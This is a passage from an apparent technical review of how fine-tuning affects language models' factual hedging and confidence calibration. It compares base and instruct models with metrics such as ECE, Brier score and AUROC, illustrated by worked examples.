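| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA | 50.2% → 70.5% | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% → 64.3% | 26.3 → 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA | 49.6% → 54.4% | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% → 49.9% | 36.3 → 44.7 |

Across all of Wu and colleagues' datasets and a second test on less well-known subjects, the share of true claims rose in all 32 comparisons. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but in only 5 of 16 for Qwen, so a model can become more accurate without becoming less informative. Dropping claims at random would not have changed the share of true claims, so the tuned models must have shifted towards claims they were more likely to get right, though these may have just been more general. The gains qualify the finding by Gekhman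 and colleagues that unknown facts do little harm if training stops early, since Wu and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data.

The other version, UNIT-ref, keeps each training answer intact and adds a list of the claims that the model is unsure about. Training on these data did not significantly change the truthfulness or informativeness of the main answer. Wu and colleagues scored the lists by averaging the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Flagging at random scores 50%, and the tuned models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%.

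The models did better, at 57% to 72%, when tested on whether they had flagged the claims that the uncertainty formula rated as uncertain. They had therefore learned something about their own uncertainty, but that uncertainty only weakly predicted whether a claim was true. Even the best possible cut-off on the formula's scores rarely identified false claims with more than 65% balanced accuracy, so a reader who checked only the flagged claims would still miss many errors.

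### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) teaches a model to choose hedges that match how consistently it answers. Eikema and colleagues applied it to three instruction-tuned models. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and added a hedge to every answer based on how many of the other nine agreed with it.

Suppose the ten answers about Eiffel's birth year are 1830 five times, 1832 three times and 1835 twice. An answer of 1830 agrees with four of the other nine, or 44%, so it is hedged with "possible". An answer of 1832 agrees with 22% and gets "unlikely", while 1835 agrees with 11% and gets "almost impossible". All ten hedged answers go into the training data. Each year therefore appears there as often as the model originally gave it, so training should change only the model's wording.

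Without extra training, the three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 for faithfulness on PopQA. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to 0.55 to 0.59. After FUT, they scored 0.71 to 0.79 if the training data had the hedges worked into the sentences, and 0.59 to 0.73 if the hedges came at the end. For the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

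The higher scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by always hedging with "possibly", so the scores alone do not show that the hedges carry information. In the published examples, however, the hedges do vary with the question. The tuned OLMo model wrote that Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of *Anything Else*, but that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to have directed *Two of Us*. The second answer reflects the model's uncertainty but is of little use to someone who wants to know who directed the film.

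### Backing off until a target is met

Conformal methods use examples with known answers to choose how far to weaken a model's claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, filter a text after the model has written it, without any tuning:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It writes five more answers, and each claim's score is the number of these that contain it.
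3. For each of n test answers with hand-checked claims, the program finds the lowest score threshold that removes every false claim.
4. To make new answers entirely correct with probability 1 − α, the program sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. It removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold and joins the rest together.

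With 25 checked answers and a target of 80%, step 4 picks the 21st threshold. The guarantee holds on average for new questions of the same kind as the checked ones. It does not ensure useful answers, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. A random score would also satisfy the guarantee but would remove more true claims.

In tests on 50 biographies, the filter raised the share with no false claims from between 25% and 30% to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy no longer gave his date and place of birth or his award nominations, but still described his career. For 50 questions that people had typed into Google, the filter raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims.

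Conformal linguistic calibration makes a claim vaguer instead of removing it, since a short answer may contain only one claim. Jiang and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B Instruct and grouped those with the same meaning. Their program starts with the most common answer and adds the most similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the whole set. If the samples for a birth year are 1830, 1832 and 1835, the claim might become "in the 1830s". The researchers used questions with known answers to find the share needed to reach a target accuracy.

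On the held-out test questions, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. The graders accepted answers less specific than the reference answer, so this gain is not evidence of more factual knowledge. Simply prompting the same model to be less specific worked poorly. The model often replaced a name with "someone" regardless of its confidence.

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 3,770 examples of such rewriting. The tuned model made claims in biographies vaguer when the prompt required more confidence, and more of the rewritten claims were true. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. As the required confidence rose, it changed the birthdate of a man called Miguel Díaz from a full date to the year 1994, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is safe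 mainly because it tells the reader almost nothing.

Cohen and colleagues discourage vague answers by rewarding detail in training. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j points, where level 1 is the most specific. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. For Obama's birthplace, the hospital would earn 1 point, Honolulu 0.71 and the United States 0.58. A model that is 95% sure of Honolulu and 99% sure of the United States has expected scores of 0.62 and 0.56, so it should answer Honolulu. If it is only 80% sure of Honolulu, that expected score drops to 0.37, and it should answer the United States.

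With this reward, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy on a test that accepts answers at several levels of detail rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Ordinary SFT on the most specific answers had already raised them to 71.5% and 58.0, so most of the accuracy gain did not depend on the reward. Some of that gain may have come from the base model learning to answer questions.

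### Fewer claims without better ones

A model can learn to write less when it is unsure without becoming more accurate in what it still writes. The Baguettotron family includes Monad, a model with 56 million parameters. The developers trained every model in the family in a single stage on synthetic questions, reasoning and answers, with no separate SFT or preference training. Symbols in the reasoning mark individual claims as certain or uncertain, and a fifth of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

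*It's All Training* compares models' descriptions of Wikipedia subjects by whether symbols for confidence or uncertainty dominated the reasoning. In the three larger models, descriptions written after mostly uncertain reasoning made 15–20% fewer claims, and a smaller share of those claims were true. For the largest model, 41% of claims were true after mostly uncertain reasoning, compared with 50% after mostly confident reasoning. The uncertainty symbols therefore predicted a higher error rate, even though the models left out some claims.

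Monad also made fewer claims per description when its reasoning was mostly uncertain, averaging 10.6 instead of 11.7. But 17% of its claims were true in both cases, so its symbols did not indicate which descriptions were more accurate. Counting claims alone would therefore have made Monad look appropriately cautious. The difference is only about one claim per description, and it comes from one very small model.

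## Calibration and discrimination: what the measures compute

A hedge such as "probably" gives only a rough idea of a model's confidence. When the confidence is a number, researchers can compare it with how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level it uses:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

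Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

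### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose we ask a model when work on the Eiffel Tower began, and it replies "Work began in 1887".

The answer-token probability comes directly from the network, but it depends on which tokens count as the answer. If the four words are single tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60, the year alone has a probability of 0.60. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.21 (the product of the four), mainly because the model might have opened with a different word. Taking the fourth root, a common correction for length, gives 0.67. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by labelling each option with a letter, so that the answer is one token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that the model also has to see the options first. Otherwise it might divide its probability between "Washington"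 and "George Washington, the first US president".

Semantic confidence is the share of a model's sampled replies that give its most common answer, however they word it. To compute it, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many replies at a temperature of 1 and use another model to reduce each reply to a short answer. "1887" and "Construction started in January 1887" count as the same answer. If 15 of 20 replies give 1887, the semantic confidence is 0.75. This can differ from the 0.60 above because the model may favour 1887 more strongly when its reply opens with other words.

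P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calculate it from the network's raw scores z for the two possible replies:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

A difference of 1.6 between the scores gives a probability of 0.83. Judging an answer is a different task from producing one, so this result may differ from the first two.

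Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "95%". Some researchers ask for a phrase instead of a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models seven phrases to choose from, ranging from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

| Method | What the researcher reads | Confidence in 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Probability of the token "1887" | 0.60 |
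| Semantic confidence | Share of 20 replies that give 1887 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" for the proposed answer 1887 | 0.83 |
| Verbalized confidence | The percentage that the model writes | 0.95 |

The same model could produce all of these invented numbers, and one question is not enough to tell which method is best calibrated. People who use a chatbot normally see only its text, so verbalized confidence matters most to them. A program that decides which answers to show can use any of the four methods.

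### Two models with the same accuracy

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts N answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and calculates

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

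Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. d' also measures discrimination, but AUROC takes every possible threshold into account.

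Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model X gives 60% confidence every time. Model Y gives 90% on half of the questions, where it is right 80% of the time, and 50% on the other half, where it is right 40% of the time.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

X's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so X's AUROC is 0.50.

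Y's confidence is 10 points too high in both halves, so its ECE is 0.10. Its Brier score is (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.21. AUROC compares each of Y's 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong answers, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of these and ties in 1,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71.

Y is worse calibrated, but its confidence carries more information about its errors. Someone with time to check 50 of Y's answers could check the half with 50% confidence and find 30 of the 40 errors. With X, any 50 answers they chose would contain about 20 errors on average.

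Y's calibration is also easy to correct. Replacing 90% with 80% and 50% with 40% lowers its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the answers are still ranked in the same order of confidence. No such replacement would help X, because X gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, any model can bring its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

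### Why ECE needs a signed companion

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on the half where it is right 80% of the time, and 30% on the half where it is right 40% of the time. Its ECE is 0.10, its Brier score 0.21 and its AUROC 0.71, the same as Y's, even though Y is overconfident and this model is underconfident. If tuning raised a model's ECE, the increase alone would not show whether the model had become overconfident or underconfident.

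*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, a signed error that is +0.10 for Y and −0.10 for the underconfident model. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value in those papers means underconfidence.

The signed error can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that gives 90% confidence where it is right 80% of the time, and 30% where it is right 40% of the time, has a signed error of 0 but an ECE of 0.10. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports both measures, though it found that such cancellation was usually minor, since most of the models it tested were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split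 calibration error exactly into overconfident and underconfident parts. These are 0.10 and 0 for Y, and 0.05 each for the model whose errors cancel.

### What else changes ECE

The choice of bins can hide errors or create them. Suppose a model gives 81% confidence on half of its answers and gets 90% of those right, then gives 89% confidence on the rest and gets 80% of those right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.09.

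Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds fewer answers. If a bin contains ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model with 60% confidence, chance alone will make its accuracy differ from 60% by an average of 12 points. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. Berta and colleagues report that binned ECE tends to overestimate calibration error, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that binned ECE can also underestimate it.

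ECE also depends on which answers a researcher scores. Kadavath and colleagues score only the option with the highest probability and put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options and use bins of equal width. Suppose a model always gives its first choice 90% and the other three options 3.3% each, but the first choice is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Scoring only the first choice gives an ECE of 0.20. Scoring all four gives 0.10, because the three unlikely options have much smaller gaps. Scoring all four also makes the signed error 0 for any model whose option probabilities add up to 1, since average confidence and average accuracy are both 25%. The signed error can therefore measure overconfidence only if the researcher scores just the chosen answer.

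Abstention can also change which answers are scored. If a model is overconfident only on hard questions and abstains on all of them, the ECE of its remaining answers will be 0.

The method used to measure confidence can matter even more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the Qwen3 4B base model had an ECE on MMLU of 0.04 when they used the probabilities of the option letters, 0.16 when they used P(True), and 0.45 when they used percentages the model wrote.

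Finally, calibration depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose that 50 of model X's questions are easy and it gets 45 of them right, while the other 50 are hard and it gets 15 right. Its ECE is 0 on the full test but 0.30 on either half alone, because it is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. Michael and colleagues found this pattern, known as the hard–easy effect, in 11 tuned models. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. When the margin was one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest versions of the task, they tended to be underconfident.

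Difficulty probably affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. This matters when comparing base and instruct models, because tuning that raises accuracy without changing confidence also reduces overconfidence.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a standard formula separates them. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets it out along with several alternatives:

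Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the three parts, we group answers with the same confidence.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated model scores 0.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. It is high when confidence sorts the answers into groups with very different accuracy.
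- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. It does not depend on the model's confidence.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Y, recalibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Y has a better Brier score than X despite worse calibration, because its resolution more than offsets its miscalibration. Terven and colleagues warn that a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then has a better Brier score than a forecast that always gives the average.

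The uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading when two models differ in accuracy. If tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.16. The Brier score of a model that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence would improve by the same amount, although its confidence still could not distinguish correct answers from errors.

If an answer has probability q of being right and the model gives it confidence p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. Measures with this property are called strictly proper. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that all strictly proper scores split into the same three kinds of term. The cross-entropy loss used to pretrain base models is strictly proper, so part of that loss is a calibration error.

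### What a smoothed ECE repairs

A tiny change in confidence can greatly change ECE. Suppose model X is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, so its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 60.1% when it is right and 59.9% when it is wrong, a bin boundary at 60% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and its ECE rises to 0.48. With boundaries at 55% and 65%, all the answers fall in one bin and its ECE is almost 0.

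*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with weighted averages. At each confidence level, the method averages the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers with similar confidence. It then averages the absolute values of these results over all levels. In the example, the differences for the right answers at 60.1% and the wrong ones at 59.9% largely cancel out, and the smoothed ECE is about 0.02.

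The width of the averaging affects the result, as bin width does. More smoothing never raises the result, so exactly one width equals the error it produces. The method uses that width, so researchers don't have to choose one. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the result stays within fixed bounds of the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a similarly named measure uses a fixed width of 0.01, so two "smooth" ECEs may not be comparable.

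For researchers who must use bins, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the result. With ten equal bins, a reported ECE of 0.04 would become 0.14. This is a cautious upper limit, and binning may often distort the result less in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE closely followed another smoothed version in tests on image classifiers. Smoothing is also unnecessary when a model uses only a few confidence values, because each value can have its own bin, as in Błasiok and Nakkiran's example of rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. Language models often write similarly rounded percentages, and in the age-at-death test GPT-4o stated only rounded numbers.

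### Calibration does not set the threshold

A calibrated model can answer everything or almost nothing, depending on how confident it must be to answer. Recalibrated Y has 80% confidence on half of its questions and 40% on the other half, and both figures match the share it gets right. It would answer every question at a threshold of 30%, half of them at 60%, and none at 90%.

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
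|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is equally well calibrated in all three rows, but its criterion, c, rises from one row to the next. The threshold that Moon applied to recalibrated P(True) scores works the same way. Raising it leaves the scores unchanged and never increases the number of questions answered.

A badly calibrated model can also be exactly as conservative as a calibrated one. At a threshold of 60%, the original Y and recalibrated Y answer the same 50 questions, so they have the same c. But at 45%, the original answers all 100 questions and the recalibrated version still answers only 50, because its confidence on the other half is 40%.

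Calibration makes a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so a confidence threshold correctly separates the questions worth answering from those it should skip. With the threshold at 0.85, a wrong answer loses about 5.7 points. The original Y would answer the questions on which it has 90% confidence, but only 80% of those answers are right, so it would lose an average of 0.33 points on each. Recalibrated Y would have 80% confidence on the same questions, so it would abstain and lose nothing.

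Two calibrated models with the same threshold can still answer different numbers of questions. At a 70% threshold, X answers none and recalibrated Y answers half, because Y can identify a group of answers that are more likely to be right. Terven and colleagues observed a similar effect when they compared two ways of deciding which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release, using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. One used the model's own P(True), and the other used a version of the model trained to recognize right answers. They calibrated both on the same 500 questions. The trained version released answers to 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for P(True), and the error rate among released answers was 14.5%, down from 23.0%. On a different set of questions, with the calibration unchanged, the trained version scored worse than always abstaining.

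In that experiment, a program applied the threshold to the model's confidence. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from a model learning from its training examples to choose "I don't know" as an answer. A model could therefore have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write "I don't know" too often or too rarely.

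## How confidence and calibration differ between base and instruct models

On multiple-choice tests, instruct models usually choose the right option more often than their base models, but most studies find that their answer-token probabilities overstate their accuracy by a wider margin. Studies disagree about verbalized confidence, largely because they ask models to rate their confidence in different answers.

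### The first comparisons

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's base models were well calibrated when choosing among lettered options, and that the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did best. In a brief side experiment, versions of these models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, so the RLHF models' probabilities were too extreme, but in a fairly regular way. At that temperature, an option with a probability of 97%, against 1% for each of three others, drops to about 68%. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration in plots from before and after post-training.

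Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested whether chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their output probabilities. They compared semantic confidence, estimated from ten samples, with a probability that the model wrote next to its answer. Using the written probability lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.08 to 0.02 on TriviaQA, from 0.22 to 0.20 on a set of science exam questions, and from 0.45 to 0.35 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered ECE further on the science questions, to 0.06, and on TruthfulQA, to 0.20.

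However, Claude 1's written probabilities were worse calibrated than its samples on two of the three tests. The comparison is also between two ways of measuring confidence in the same tuned model, so it can't show whether tuning improved verbalized confidence. To test that, researchers have to ask base models to state their confidence as well.

### Six matched pairs on MMLU

The three-condition experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provides the clearest measurements. The table gives their MMLU results, with confidence measured by the probabilities of the option letters.

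| Pair | Accuracy, base → instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
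| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 68.1% → 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

With the same plain prompt, the tuned weights raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The average ECE more than tripled, and it rose at both steps in all six pairs. The template therefore makes calibration worse, but the weights account for most of the increase in ECE. The average Brier score also got worse, by 6.5 points from the weights and 1.5 from the template, even though higher accuracy would normally improve it.

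Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these Brier scores as covering all four options, but the values are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B scores 0.42 with its template, while an average over all four options could not exceed about 0.36 for a model with its 58% accuracy.

If the scores cover only the chosen answer, a model that always gave its answer 100% would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which would mean it was almost certain of nearly every answer. Gemma 3 27B was similar, with an error rate of 25.5% and an ECE of 0.25, and the Qwen3 models had ECEs not far below their error rates. The two Llama models had ECEs of about half their error rates. After tuning, the larger model in each family had a lower ECE than the smaller one, mainly because it made fewer mistakes.

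### Confidence in all four options

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models directly about their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer, then measured confidence using P(True), a written percentage, or a confidence phrase. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25%.

The table gives the average ECE of the six pairs. For the last two rows, the researchers placed the proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

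| Model and prompt | P(True) | Written percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Instruct, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Instruct, chat template, answer in assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Instruct, chat template, answer in user's message | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The change in weights again had a more consistent effect than the template. With the plain prompt, ECE was higher for the instruct model than for the base model in all 18 comparisons (six model pairs with three methods each). Adding the template, with the answer in the assistant's turn, raised the averages further but lowered ECE in six of the 18 cases.

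### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

The last two rows of the table test whether models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, as Kadavath and colleagues had suspected. On average, moving the answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn raised P(True) by 15.8 percentage points, written percentages by 18.1 and confidence phrases by 26.8. The increase appeared in all six instruct models with all three methods. Some wrong options that received almost no confidence in the user's message received as much as 60% in the assistant's turn.

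The confidence figures were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. It was between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. On school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on ordinary MMLU, where confidence rose by 7.6 points when measured with P(True), 11.2 with percentages and 22.2 with phrases.

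Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. In an ordinary conversation, that would be partly reasonable, since the instruct models' own choices on MMLU were right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. But the experiment places every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen, so an option's appearance there is not evidence that it is correct. Some of the extra confidence may therefore come from a cue that is normally informative.

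For percentages and phrases, the prompts also differed in wording. One used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. The result doesn't conflict with De Marez and colleagues' evidence that models give in to users who endorse a wrong answer, because the user in this experiment presents an answer without endorsing it.

Moving an answer into the user's message lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but this is weak evidence that the models became better at recognizing errors. When three-quarters of the proposed answers are wrong and the model is overconfident, lowering its confidence in all of them will also reduce ECE.

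### Confidence in the chosen answer only

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three matched pairs on three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and this answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

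| Pair and test | Accuracy, base → instruct | Average stated confidence | ECE, answer probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.04 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.02 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.47 |
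| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.01 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
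| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.16 |

The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen2.5 on MMLU is an especially clear case because tuning hardly changed its accuracy but made it concentrate its probability much more heavily. A measure of how evenly it spread probability over the options, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.13. Accuracy improved less consistently than in the six-pair study, with statistically significant gains in four of the nine comparisons and a significant loss for Qwen2.5 on CommonsenseQA.

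Instruct models stated higher confidence than their base models in all nine comparisons, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in six. The base models were underconfident in eight of the nine, so the increase often brought confidence closer to accuracy. On ARC-Easy, for example, the Llama base model's average confidence was 33 points below its accuracy, while the instruct model's was 8 points above its own.

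ECE can therefore fall even when a model changes from underconfident to overconfident. One of the nine base results was overconfident on average, compared with six of the nine instruct results. For someone deciding whether to check an answer, a model that is 8 points overconfident may be worse than one that is 33 points underconfident, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when the model is poorly calibrated. On MMLU, the instruct version of Qwen2.5 stated an average confidence only 3 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.30, so its confidence was far too high for some groups of answers and far too low for others. The base models' low stated confidence may partly reflect how a text predictor completes an unfamiliar prompt. For example, the Qwen2.5 base model stated an average confidence of 27% on CommonsenseQA,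 where it got 85% of the questions right.

Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for its answer. In all nine comparisons, the instruct model's explanations were more alike than the base model's. Agreement among an instruct model's repeated outputs is therefore weaker evidence that its answer is right than it may appear.

### Why the two studies disagree

Suppose a base model and its instruct version both choose the right option 75% of the time. When asked about any option, the base model gives a confidence of 50% and the instruct model gives 90%.

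| Answers the researcher asks about | Share that are right | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen option | 75% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| All four options in turn | 25% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The same change in stated confidence improves calibration on the chosen answer alone but greatly worsens it across all the options. The real models did not give all four options the same confidence, but their totals of 198% to 315% indicate that they gave far too much to wrong ones.

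Each study's findings therefore hold for the quantity it measured. People who use a chatbot usually see only the answer it chose, so the scores from Proskurina and colleagues are closer to what matters to them. Asking about all four options better tests how a model responds when someone asks it to check a wrong answer from elsewhere.

The prompts may also contribute to the disagreement. Proskurina and colleagues labelled the answer as "selected" but didn't place it in the assistant's turn, which should weaken any effect of the model treating the answer as its own. The base model's calibration also matters, because higher confidence can improve calibration only if the base model is underconfident.

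Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and found that the instruct model was less well calibrated than the base model. The ECE of written confidence was 0.17 for the base model and 0.24 for the instruct model when the researchers asked about the chosen answer, and 0.35 and 0.65 when they asked about every option with the plain prompt. The ECE of answer probabilities was about 5 points higher for the instruct model in both studies.

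Proskurina and colleagues' results conflict with the advice to ask models for their confidence. Stated confidence never had a lower ECE than answer probabilities in their tests, although the two were tied for the instruct version of Llama on ARC-Easy. Tian and colleagues mostly found the opposite. They used larger chat models, open questions and confidence estimated from samples, and any of these differences might explain the conflict. Even in their study, asking helped much less consistently for Llama 2 70B Chat than for the GPT models.

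### Languages missing from the tuning data

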